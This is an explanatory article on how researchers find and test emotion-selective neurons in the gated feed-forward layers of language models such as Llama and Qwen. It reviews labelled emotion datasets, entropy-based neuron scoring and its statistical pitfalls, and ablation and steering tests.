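# Emotion-selective neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models

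## Feed-forward neurons and what it means to call one selective

A large language model contains a very large number of simple internal units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Some are active more often on text that expresses anger than on text that expresses happiness, and others are more often active on text that expresses fear or disgust. Since 2025, several research groups have looked for such neurons in open models, chiefly Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and have silenced or amplified them to see whether the model's handling of emotion changes. A neuron is usually called an emotion neuron if it meets a stated cut-off on a stated score for an emotion. Meeting the cut-off does not show that the neuron has any causal effect or represents the emotion in any useful sense.

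### Tokens and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and English text averages 3.94 characters per token, according to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. In Llama 3 8B, the version with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the 8B model and 80 in the 70B model. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, which therefore holds a running total of everything the layers have contributed. This running total is called the residual stream, a notion that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

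Each layer has two parts. Attention comes first and brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. The feed-forward layer, also known as the MLP, comes second and works on every token separately. With $x$ for the stream as it enters and Norm for a rescaling step,

$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde{x})).$$

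After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so its neurons can respond only to information already in that token's vector. At the last word of "she slammed the door", a neuron could respond to anger only if attention, in the same layer or an earlier one, had moved information from "slammed" into the vector for "door".

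### The feed-forward layer, plain and gated

In its original form the feed-forward layer multiplies the rescaled vector $x$ by a matrix that makes it wider, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to its old width. Leaving out constant terms, and taking one coordinate of the wide hidden layer at a time, this comes to

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,v_i, \qquad a_i = \max(0,\; k_i \cdot x).$$

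A neuron is one term of this sum, with input weights $k_i$, an activation $a_i$, and output weights $v_i$. The product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points roughly the same way as $k_i$, so the input weights determine which inputs activate the neuron. The neuron then adds its output weights, called its write vector, to the residual stream, scaled by the activation.

Llama and Qwen use a later, gated form. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several gated layers, among them SwiGLU, which gives each neuron two sets of input weights: $g_i$ for the gate and $u_i$ for a second, linear branch. The activation is the product of the two branches:

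$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Swish behaves much like the plain rule, near zero for strongly negative $z$ and near $z$ for strongly positive $z$, but it dips slightly below zero in between. The layer's output is still the sum of the write vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. SwiGLU still predicted held-out text slightly better than the plain layer (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better), though he had no explanation for the gain. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, and so do the dense Qwen3 models, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and the 70B model has about 2.3 million.

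A plain neuron can only add its write vector or contribute nothing, whereas a gated neuron can also subtract it (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). Suppose the gate input is 3, which Swish turns into a gate activation of about 2.86. If the linear branch gives 2, the neuron adds about 5.7 times its write vector; if the linear branch gives −2, it subtracts the same amount. The gate activation is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Among the emotion studies, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the full product, while *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines activation with the plain formula, although the Llama models it examines are gated.

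Even knowing the sign of a neuron's activation isn't enough to tell whether the neuron strengthens or weakens what it responds to. Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between input weights and write vectors in 12 models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tended to write a direction similar to one they detect, which strengthens it. In later layers the tendency reversed, and many neurons wrote roughly the opposite direction, which weakens it. The study was not about emotion, but if the pattern carries over, a late-layer neuron that is reliably active on angry text might well weaken the model's representation of anger.

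### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed the most influential reading of what these neurons do. It calls a neuron's input weights a key and its write vector a value. The layer returns the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly the input matches its key. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the same reading as one interpretation of the layer.

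To test the idea, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 plain neurons per layer, and sampled ten neurons from each layer. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most and had graduate students look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the retrieved beginnings. In the lower layers, the beginnings often shared only their last word. In the higher layers, they tended to share a subject. For example, the beginnings that most activated one neuron in layer 16 were about television shows.

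The values were harder to interpret. The researchers multiplied each write vector by the model's output matrix to rank the vocabulary by how much the vector raises each token's score. They then checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the neuron's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but still a small minority of neurons.

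I would not read the result as support for one neuron per concept, and the numbers themselves discourage it.

The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, an early sign that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. They saw only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, so their findings don't cover its weaker activations. Neurons also act together. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every individual neuron in it.

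### The sentiment neuron

An earlier finding in a recurrent network inspired the search for emotion neurons. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a multiplicative LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, which is roughly the next character. The network reads text one byte at a time and carries forward a state of 4,096 numbers, which it updates at every step. The "sentiment neuron" was one of those numbers, not a feed-forward neuron. A recurrent unit can hold its value from one character to the next and so keep a running estimate of a review's tone, whereas a feed-forward neuron computes its activation afresh at each token and has no memory of its own.

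The network never received a sentiment label during training. Afterwards, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it, took the final state for each, and fitted a linear classifier to separate positive from negative reviews. They used a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units towards zero, and one unit stood out among the weights that remained. On film reviews from the IMDB website, its values formed two separate humps, one for each sentiment. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The researchers took this to suggest that almost everything the network retained about sentiment was held in a single number.

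They then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text. At +1 it praised hammocks and trousers, and at −1 it mostly complained about broken or ill-fitting goods. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, which the researchers thought might be because the training set had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed random samples and gave no success rate, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

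Two years later Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, went back to the same network and trained new classifiers with the sentiment neuron removed, or with nothing else. Their accuracies, in per cent, on three collections of short reviews and on the longer IMDB reviews were:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
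|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on every collection, and on the first it raised accuracy slightly. The unit alone came close to the full set only on IMDB, the collection used for the original claim; on the short reviews it was about three points less accurate. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random a thousand times, and most of these draws outperformed the sentiment neuron. Comparing a hundred units with one favors the hundred, but the result does show that information about sentiment was spread widely through the state.

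Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the features of a classifier, which they then retrained, and left the language model intact. Their result therefore does not show that the language model could work without the unit. Neither study tested whether the model needed the unit to write a negative review.

### From sentiment to emotions

In these studies, sentiment is a single axis from negative to positive. Most studies of emotion neurons instead use the six basic emotions from the psychologist Paul Ekman's 1992 formulation: happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Lee and colleagues, who present emotion neurons as an extension of the sentiment neuron, use this list, as do Wang and colleagues.

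Four of the six emotions (anger, sadness, fear and disgust) are usually unpleasant, and surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant. A neuron that only tracked negativity would therefore look selective for anger if researchers compared angry text with happy text, but much less so if they compared it with sad, fearful or disgusted text. To try to separate anger from negativity in their data, Wang and colleagues wrote 160 everyday scenarios with the help of a language model and gave each a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome. They then had the model under study respond to every outcome in all six emotions, so that angry responses follow good and neutral outcomes as well as bad ones.

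Whether a neuron counts as selective always depends on the set of labels and the body of text used, so the same neuron may no longer qualify if either changes.

### Selective, necessary, sufficient

Calling a neuron an "anger neuron" can mean that it responds selectively to anger, that it is necessary for the model to process anger, or that activating it is enough to produce anger in the output. Each of these can be true without the others. A neuron may respond selectively to anger but be unnecessary because a dozen others serve the same function. Another may be necessary for processing every emotion, and grammar too, without being selective for any emotion. A third may push the output towards angry words when it is artificially set to a high value, yet rarely be active on angry text.

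Researchers can establish selectivity by observation alone, by running labelled text through the model and comparing each neuron's activations across labels. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will look selective by chance, so the pattern should also hold on text that wasn't used to select them. Texts with different labels should also match in topic and vocabulary, or a neuron that responds to swear words will look like one that responds to anger.

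Direct evidence shows that such observations can mislead about what a model uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined grammatical attributes such as number and gender in two multilingual models. They ranked neurons in three ways, checked how well a classifier could recover the attribute from the top of each ranking, and then altered those neurons inside the model. A simple ranking by differences in average value did not excel in the classifier test, but it picked out more neurons that the model used than the other two did. The information a classifier could find therefore overlapped with the information the model used but was not identical to it. The neurons in this study were coordinates of the word vectors, but the lesson also applies to feed-forward neurons.

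Showing that a model needs certain neurons therefore requires an intervention. The researcher masks the neurons, replacing their activations with zero or an average during a run, and measures how much worse the model performs. Performance should drop more than it does when the same number of other neurons in the same layers are masked, since masking enough neurons of any kind does damage. Antverg and Belinkov also want the model's predictions to change for the attribute in question and for no other. A missing effect is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues warn that it does not prove the absence of emotion neurons, because other neurons may compensate. That is fair, but if the model does just as well without a set of neurons, it did not need them for that task, and one can only make the weaker claim that they normally contribute.

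To test sufficiency, the researcher instead raises the activations on a neutral prompt that contains no request for emotion, and checks whether the emotion appears in the output. Fixing the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1 was a test of this kind. Such a test needs a comparison with other neurons changed by the same amount, and a check that the text stays coherent. Even a clear success is limited evidence, because the rest of the network still does most of the computation. Setting a neuron far outside its normal range also shows only what it can cause, which may differ from what it does when the model processes ordinary text.

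## Labelled emotion data and how activations are recorded

Every search for emotion neurons starts with texts or recordings labelled by emotion. Researchers run this material through the model, record how each neuron responds, and summarize the results in a table with one row per neuron and one column per emotion. They then work mostly from the table, and no way of scoring it can separate emotion from other differences between the texts, such as more exclamation marks in the angry ones.

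### Synthetic dialogues

Dialogues in public datasets often mix several emotions, so Lee and colleagues had language models write new ones. They started with 315 topics and asked GPT-4o for a short alternative to each, which doubled the pool, and repeated this until they had 5,040. Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote ten short two-person dialogues for every pairing of topic and emotion, 302,400 in all. They instructed it to convey the emotion vividly throughout.

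GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had written the dialogues, judged the results. A dialogue was kept if at least three of four labels matched the intended emotion. Because the intended emotion counted as one of the four, only two judges had to agree with it, and one of them could be Gemini 1.5 Flash. The filter removed 8,685 dialogues, just under 3 per cent, and left 293,715. The high pass rate suggests that the labels are mostly right, but also that the emotions in the dialogues are exaggerated.

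The published counts don't quite fit this rule. Gemini wrote 50,400 dialogues per emotion, but Lee and colleagues list 55,054 for happiness and 51,549 for sadness. They list only 38,709 for surprise, a shortfall larger than the total number of dialogues removed. Perhaps they relabelled a dialogue when the judges agreed on a different emotion. If so, the happiness data would include some text that Gemini wrote to express surprise.

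Lee and colleagues held out 5 per cent of the dialogues, about 14,700, to test the effect of masking the neurons. Gemini generated these dialogues as well as the rest, and a random split would put nearly every topic in both sets. Testing on the held-out dialogues can reveal neurons that looked selective by chance, but it is much less likely to reveal neurons that respond to patterns in Gemini's writing, because the test set contains those patterns too.

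### One event, six replies

Wang and colleagues' dataset, SEV (Scenario-Event with Valence), is much smaller. It has 160 scenarios with three outcomes each, giving 480 event descriptions, and the same descriptions are used for every emotion. GPT-4o mini wrote the scenarios as neutral first-person sentences about eight areas of daily life, such as work, health and housing. In one example, a manager praises a weekly report, merely notes it, or asks for it to be redone. The three versions keep the same people and time and are similar in length, and the prompt forbade explicit emotion words.

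The researchers prompted the model under study (Llama 3.2 3B in the main experiments) with each event six times, asking for a reply in a different emotion each time. They used GPT-4o mini to classify whether the tone of each of the 2,880 replies matched the instruction, and checked its classifications by hand. They used only the 98.85 per cent of replies that matched.

The six runs on one event allow a subtraction. Write $a_{i,s,e}$ for the activation of neuron $i$ on event $s$ under the instruction for emotion $e$. With all six replies available for each of $N$ events, the entry in the table is

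$$\delta_{i,e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\Big(a_{i,s,e} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'} a_{i,s,e'}\Big).$$

Anything the event contributes equally to all six runs cancels out. If a neuron is equally active under every emotional instruction and inactive under a neutral one, its response also cancels out, so a general "emotional reply" neuron would have a row of zeros.

Wang and colleagues treat the average over the six emotions as a neutral baseline, but four of the six are unpleasant. If a neuron has an activation of 1 for anger, sadness, fear and disgust, and 0 for happiness and surprise, its average is 0.67. Subtracting that average gives entries of +0.33 for each unpleasant emotion and −0.67 for the other two. A neuron that tracks only unpleasantness therefore appears mildly selective for a particular emotion in each of four columns.

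### Human speech

Audio-language models accept sound as well as text, so researchers can use recordings of people. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 on three collections: IEMOCAP (conversations between pairs of actors), MELD (scenes from a television comedy) and MSP-Podcast (clips from podcasts). The model receives a clip and picks one of five emotion labels. Four are always anger, happiness, sadness and neutral; the fifth is frustration in IEMOCAP and surprise in the other two.

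The researchers recorded activations only when the model identified the emotion correctly, to keep its failures out of the statistics. They used up to 200 clips per emotion from IEMOCAP and MELD, and 800 or 1,000 from MSP-Podcast. On the balanced test sets, the models were right 45 to 65 per cent of the time, so the rule probably excludes a large share of the speech and leaves the clips whose emotion the models can identify easily.

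The rule keeps only clips where the label and the model's answer agree, so the remaining data cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to an angry voice from one that becomes active whenever the model is about to answer "anger". Calm clips that the model mistook for angry ones would separate the two, but the rule discards them.

### Which number goes into the table

Researchers must decide at which tokens to record. Lee and colleagues count over all tokens with a given label. If neuron $i$ is active on $f_{i,e}$ of the $T_e$ tokens labelled $e$, its activation probability is

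$$P_{i,e} = \frac{f_{i,e}}{T_e}.$$

Neurons that respond to a single word can easily appear emotion-selective on this measure. Suppose a neuron is active only on "furious", which accounts for one in a thousand tokens in the angry dialogues and never occurs in the others. Its activation probability is 0.001 for anger and zero elsewhere, so it counts as perfectly selective under any score based on relative proportions, including entropy.

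Wang and colleagues record activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the "furious" neuron would usually be inactive. At that token, attention can gather information from the whole prompt, and the model is computing how to start its reply. This choice favors neurons that help sum up the input or prepare the output, and it misses neurons that are active only earlier in the text.

Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, leave the instruction's tokens out of the count, which could otherwise bias the comparison between emotions. An instruction of 100 tokens makes up two thirds of the total when the dialogue has 50 tokens, but only half when it has 100. If angry dialogues were shorter than sad ones, a neuron that responded only to the instruction would seem selective for anger.

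A gated neuron offers two different numbers to record. Both speech studies use the gate activation, while Wang and colleagues use the full product. As the earlier example showed, a positive gate leaves open whether the neuron adds or subtracts its write vector. The same holds for a slightly negative gate, which a count treats as inactive:

| Gate input | Gate activation | Linear branch | Product | Gate counts as active? | Effect on the residual stream |
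|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 | Yes | Adds the write vector |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 | Yes | Subtracts it |
| −1 | −0.27 | −4 | 1.1 | No | Adds it |
| −1 | −0.27 | 4 | −1.1 | No | Subtracts it |

A neuron's gate could be positive on 40 per cent of both angry and happy tokens while its linear branch is positive on the angry tokens and negative on the happy ones. The neuron would then push the stream in opposite directions for the two emotions, but the gate table would show the same count for both.

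Counting how often the product is above zero wouldn't solve the problem. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, flipping the signs of both a neuron's linear input weights and its write vector leaves its behavior unchanged. The flip reverses the product's sign, so a neuron counted as active on 70 per cent of tokens could equally have been counted as active on 30 per cent. The product's sign is therefore meaningful only in combination with the write vector. The flip doesn't affect the gate's sign, which makes that sign more sensible to count, although it doesn't determine the direction in which the neuron writes.

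Counts also don't reflect how strongly a neuron activates. If a gate is above zero on half of the tokens for both emotions, but its value when active is 0.1 on happy text and 3 on angry text, the two counts are identical while the averages are very different. However, a few extreme values can dominate an average, and positive and negative products can cancel. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues approximate the sampling variance of a count as $P(1-P)/T$, where $P$ is the fraction of tokens on which the neuron is active and $T$ is the number of tokens. For a neuron active on 10 per cent of 10,000 tokens, that gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The true error is probably larger, because tokens from the same clip share a speaker and a context and so are not independent.

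### What else differs between the labels

Besides the emotion itself, at least five things can differ between texts with different labels. The designs deal with them very differently:

| Possible confound | Lee and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, three speech collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion words | Not controlled | Banned from events, but the instruction names the emotion | Not controlled |
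| Topic | Same topic list for every emotion | Same event for every emotion | Not controlled |
| Style | Not controlled | Same event wording for every emotion | Not controlled, in wording or voice |
| Instruction | Same for every emotion | Different for every emotion | Same for every emotion, options in random order |
| Generator's habits | Not controlled | Largely cancel in the subtraction | Absent from the speech |

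Balancing the topic list does not fully separate content from emotion. A disgusted dialogue about a restaurant will probably turn to dirt or spoiled food and a happy one to a good meal, so neurons that respond to dirt can still look selective for disgust. In speech, style is also hard to separate from emotion. People often raise their voices in anger, so a neuron that responds to loudness would look selective for anger.

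SEV controls for the most variables, but it still has a serious confound. The inputs for the six runs on one event differ only in the emotion named in the instruction. Wang and colleagues found that their averaged emotion vectors were perfectly separable in the first layer, as one would expect if attention copied information about that word to the last token. They later added these vectors to the model's activations without the instruction, and 91 per cent of replies on new events had the intended tone. The recorded difference can therefore produce an emotional reply, but an internal copy of the instruction could do the same.

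In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested how much emotion words matter by writing 96 short vignettes without them, covering eight emotions, each in three topic areas. One describes grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and an urn. He trained linear classifiers on the internal states of six Llama and Gemma models and compared the vignettes with 80 texts that contained emotion words. The classifiers separated emotional from neutral vignettes perfectly. At telling the eight emotions apart, they scored lower on the vignettes than on the texts with emotion words, by 1 to 2 per cent in the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and by 5 to 7 per cent in those with 1 billion.

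Models evidently represent much of a text's emotion without emotion words. However, the two sets of texts also differ in author and source, so we can't attribute the size of the drop to the words alone. A classifier that reads a whole vector also doesn't show what any one neuron responds to, so a neuron from Lee and colleagues' list could still be a detector for the word "furious".

The multilingual study gives the best indication of how much depends on the choice of corpus. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues used speech in twelve languages, with one corpus for each, and split a neuron's activation probability for language $\ell$ and emotion $e$ into parts:

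$$P^{(\ell,e)} = m + u^{(\ell)} + b^{(e)} + \gamma^{(\ell,e)} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's general activity, $u$ a shift for the language, $b$ an emotion effect common to all languages, $\gamma$ an emotion effect specific to one language, and $\varepsilon$ noise. Among the top-ranked neurons, the common effect made up between 30 per cent (Qwen2.5-Omni) and 59 per cent (MiniCPM-o 4.5) of the emotion-related variation. The rest is specific to individual languages or corpora, and these two effects can't be separated because the study used one corpus per language. Beyond about 50 clips, adding more clips from one language did not help find neurons that worked in others.

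Text models may be just as sensitive to the corpus. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed nearly the same procedure as Lee and colleagues on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but used DailyDialog, an existing collection of hand-labelled conversations. They found emotion neurons concentrated near the top of the network, whereas Lee and colleagues had found most of them in the middle. The two groups' entropy formulas also differ slightly, so the data may not fully explain the different results.

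### Recognising an emotion and expressing one

Recognising an emotion in the input and expressing one in the output are different tasks, and the studies don't all examine the same one. For example, a support chatbot that reads about a death should recognise grief but reply calmly. Lee and colleagues look for neurons involved in recognition by prompting the model to name the emotion in a dialogue, and Zhao, Schuller and Sisman do so by asking for the emotion in a voice. Wang and colleagues look for neurons involved in expression, and their subtraction removes most of what the model recognises in the event.

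Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, studied emotional expression in speech. They asked three models to repeat a recorded sentence in a different emotion and logged gate activations during generation. They kept only the attempts in which a separate emotion classifier detected the target emotion and the wording stayed close to the original, with a word error rate of at most 15 per cent. The limit on word errors largely rules out that the model conveyed anger by choosing angrier words. However, the error rate is calculated from the text the model produces alongside the audio, so it would miss words that the synthetic voice garbled.

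The same neurons may well serve both emotion recognition and expression, since a model could use what it has learned about how angry people talk for either task. But a neuron found with one task is only a candidate for the other. The recognition and expression studies both include Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, so researchers could compare the two sets of neurons within the same model.

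## Scoring neurons by the entropy of their activation

To rank several hundred thousand neurons, researchers need to reduce each neuron's activation probabilities for the different emotions to a single number. Lee and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both use entropy, which measures how evenly a neuron's activation is spread across the emotions. A neuron equally active on all six emotions has the highest possible entropy, and a neuron active on only one has an entropy of zero. The method comes from research on multilingual models, where the evidence for it is considerably stronger than for emotions.

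### Neurons for particular languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that multilingual models use for one language and not for others. They ran Wikipedia articles in seven languages through Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 100 million tokens per language, and recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron's gate activation was above zero. From these shares they calculated each neuron's language activation probability entropy (LAPE) and kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest values.

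They then set the neurons for one language to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. Its predictions worsened mostly in the language whose neurons were silenced. In a second test, LLaMA-2 70B answered open-ended questions and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Silencing the Chinese neurons lowered the average grade for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, compared with 4.18 for random neurons. Related languages were harder to separate. Silencing the French neurons lowered the grade for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, almost as far as silencing the Spanish neurons did (2.01).

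Tang and colleagues also tried a variant that used each neuron's average activation instead of the share of tokens on which it was active. The neurons it found were less specific to one language. For example, silencing the Indonesian ones also harmed the model's Spanish.

### The calculation for emotions

Lee and colleagues replaced the languages with six emotions. They divide each neuron's six activation probabilities $P_{i,e}$ by their total, so that they sum to one, and take the entropy of the result:

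$$\hat{P}_{i,e} = \frac{P_{i,e}}{\sum_{e'} P_{i,e'}}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{e} \hat{P}_{i,e}\,\ln \hat{P}_{i,e}.$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and its maximum for six emotions is $\ln 6$, about 1.79. Lee and colleagues rank all the neurons in the model together and keep the 1 per cent with the lowest entropy, which is about 4,588 of the 458,752 neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

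Consider two neurons that both prefer anger. Neuron A is active on 1 per cent of angry tokens and 0.2 per cent of tokens for each other emotion. Its probabilities add up to 2 per cent, so its scaled values are 0.5 for anger and 0.1 for each of the rest. Neuron B is active on 60 per cent of angry tokens and 30 per cent of the others, which gives scaled values of 2/7 and 1/7. Their entropies are

$$H_A = 0.5\ln 2 + 5\,(0.1 \ln 10) \approx 1.50, \qquad H_B = \tfrac{2}{7}\ln\tfrac{7}{2} + 5\,\big(\tfrac{1}{7}\ln 7\big) \approx 1.75.$$

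By this score, A is much more selective than B. But when the text is angry, A is active on only 8 more tokens per thousand, while B is active on 300 more. A score based on differences in activation probability would rank B first.

This happens because the scaling step divides by the total, which removes all information about how active a neuron is overall. A neuron with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 per cent therefore has exactly the same entropy as B. Frequently active neurons also can't reach low entropy. If a neuron is active on half of the tokens for each of five emotions, its entropy can't fall below 1.75 even if it is active on every angry token, because that is only twice its rate for the other emotions.

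An approximation makes the general pattern clearer. For $k$ emotions, write each scaled probability as $(1+d_e)/k$, where $d_e$ is the relative deviation from the neuron's own average. The deviations sum to zero. For small $d$, $(1+d)\ln(1+d)$ is close to $d + d^2/2$, so for a nearly even profile

$$H = \ln k - \frac{1}{k}\sum_e (1+d_e)\ln(1+d_e) \;\approx\; \ln k - \frac{1}{2k}\sum_e d_e^2 \;=\; \ln k - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{CV}^2.$$

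CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the neuron's probabilities divided by their average. For neuron B, the standard deviation is 11.2 percentage points and the average is 35 per cent, so the CV is 0.32. The formula then gives 1.74, close to the true value. For neuron A, it gives 1.39 instead of the true 1.50, because A's profile is far from even.

Ranking nearly even neurons by entropy therefore amounts to ranking them by relative variation. To match B's score, a neuron active on 35 per cent of tokens needs a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, but one active on 0.35 per cent needs only about a tenth of a percentage point.

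Low entropy also doesn't show which emotion a neuron prefers, or whether it prefers only one. Suppose a neuron is active on 40 per cent of tokens for each of anger, sadness, fear and disgust, and on 10 per cent for each of happiness and surprise. Its entropy is 1.66, so it ranks as more selective than B, even though it responds to unpleasant emotions in general. A neuron that is never active on angry tokens, but is active on 30 per cent of tokens for each of the other five emotions, has an even lower entropy of 1.61, although it doesn't distinguish among those five.

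Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with their having selected many neurons of the first kind. In the 8-billion-parameter model, their anger and disgust sets overlap by 48 per cent, while the happiness set overlaps with either by only 4 to 8 per cent. But neurons that respond specifically to something anger and disgust share, such as moral disapproval, would also produce this overlap.

### How chance produces low entropy

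Activation probabilities are estimates from a limited amount of text. Suppose a neuron has no preference for any emotion, each emotion has the same number of tokens, and the neuron is active $n$ times in total. Chance will spread those activations unevenly. If the neuron is rarely active, its count for each emotion behaves roughly like a Poisson variable with mean $n/k$, whose variance equals its mean. The expected value of $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is then about $(k-1)/n$, and the approximation above gives an average entropy of

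$$\mathbb{E}[H] \approx \ln k - \frac{k-1}{2n}.$$

The formula is too rough for very small $n$, but one can work out those averages exactly. For six emotions they are:

| Total activations | Average entropy of a neuron with no preference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.49 |
| 60 | 1.75 |
| 600 | 1.79 |

A neuron that is active only once gets the same score as a perfectly selective one. On average, an unselective neuron scores about as low as neuron A if it is active ten times, and about as low as neuron B if it is active sixty times.

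The G-test is a standard test for this kind of unevenness, and its statistic here is $2n(\ln k - H)$. Ranking by entropy alone ignores $n$, the number of activations, so a neuron with 5 of its 10 activations on angry text scores the same as one with 5,000 of 10,000, provided the rest are spread in the same way.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the dataset. With 20,000 tokens per emotion, a neuron active on one token in 2,000 has the sixty activations shown in the table. Lee and colleagues have far more text. If their dialogues average 50 tokens, they have over two million tokens per emotion, and only neurons active on about one token in 200,000 would be measured that poorly. Neuron A's preference would then be real, since it would rest on more than 20,000 tokens from angry dialogues.

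However, activations within a dialogue are not independent. A neuron that responds to the word "volcano" might be active sixty times, six times in each of ten dialogues. If the emotions of those dialogues are unrelated to the neuron, its average entropy is 1.49, the value for ten independent activations, rather than 1.75, the value for sixty. The entropy of a neuron for a rare topic can therefore be based on very little independent evidence, even in a large dataset.

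A shuffled-label test would measure how many of the selected neurons could be due to chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the emotion labels among the dialogues, keeping the number of dialogues per emotion the same, and recalculates every neuron's entropy. All tokens in a dialogue need to keep the same label, because shuffling labels token by token would break up the clusters and underestimate the noise. In Lee and colleagues' data, the researcher could also shuffle labels only among dialogues on the same topic, which would preserve the balance of topics.

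The researcher then counts how many neurons fall below the cut-off set using the real data, and repeats the procedure many times. If the real labels put 4,588 neurons below the cut-off and the shuffled labels put an average of 900 there, chance could explain about a fifth of the selection. If the shuffled labels put nearly 4,588 there, the selection would not be evidence of selectivity. The test need not take much computing time, because the researcher can prepare twenty shuffled sets of labels in advance and keep twenty extra tables of counts while the model processes the text once.

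Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report such a test. A selection that passed it could still be due to confounds such as topic or style.

### The minimum-activity threshold

Tang and colleagues partly addressed the problem of rarely active neurons by requiring a neuron's activation probability to exceed a threshold for at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of activation probabilities across all neurons and languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, the threshold was 0.515, so a neuron qualified only if it was active on more than half of the tokens in some language. Neuron A would fail such a test for emotions and neuron B would pass.

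Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) give the clearest reason for the rule in later work on languages, *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*. They explain that it discards inactive neurons that "achieve low entropy trivially". Without it, the lowest 1 per cent can fill up with neurons that respond to a single rare word or were active a few times by chance. Silencing such neurons would change little because they are rarely active. A researcher who found no effect might wrongly conclude that the model compensates for the loss.

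The order of the steps also matters. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) remove the weakly active neurons first and then take those with the lowest entropy. Tang and colleagues evidently did the same, since they selected about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, which is 1 per cent of all 2.29 million. Removing the weakly active neurons last would have left fewer than that.

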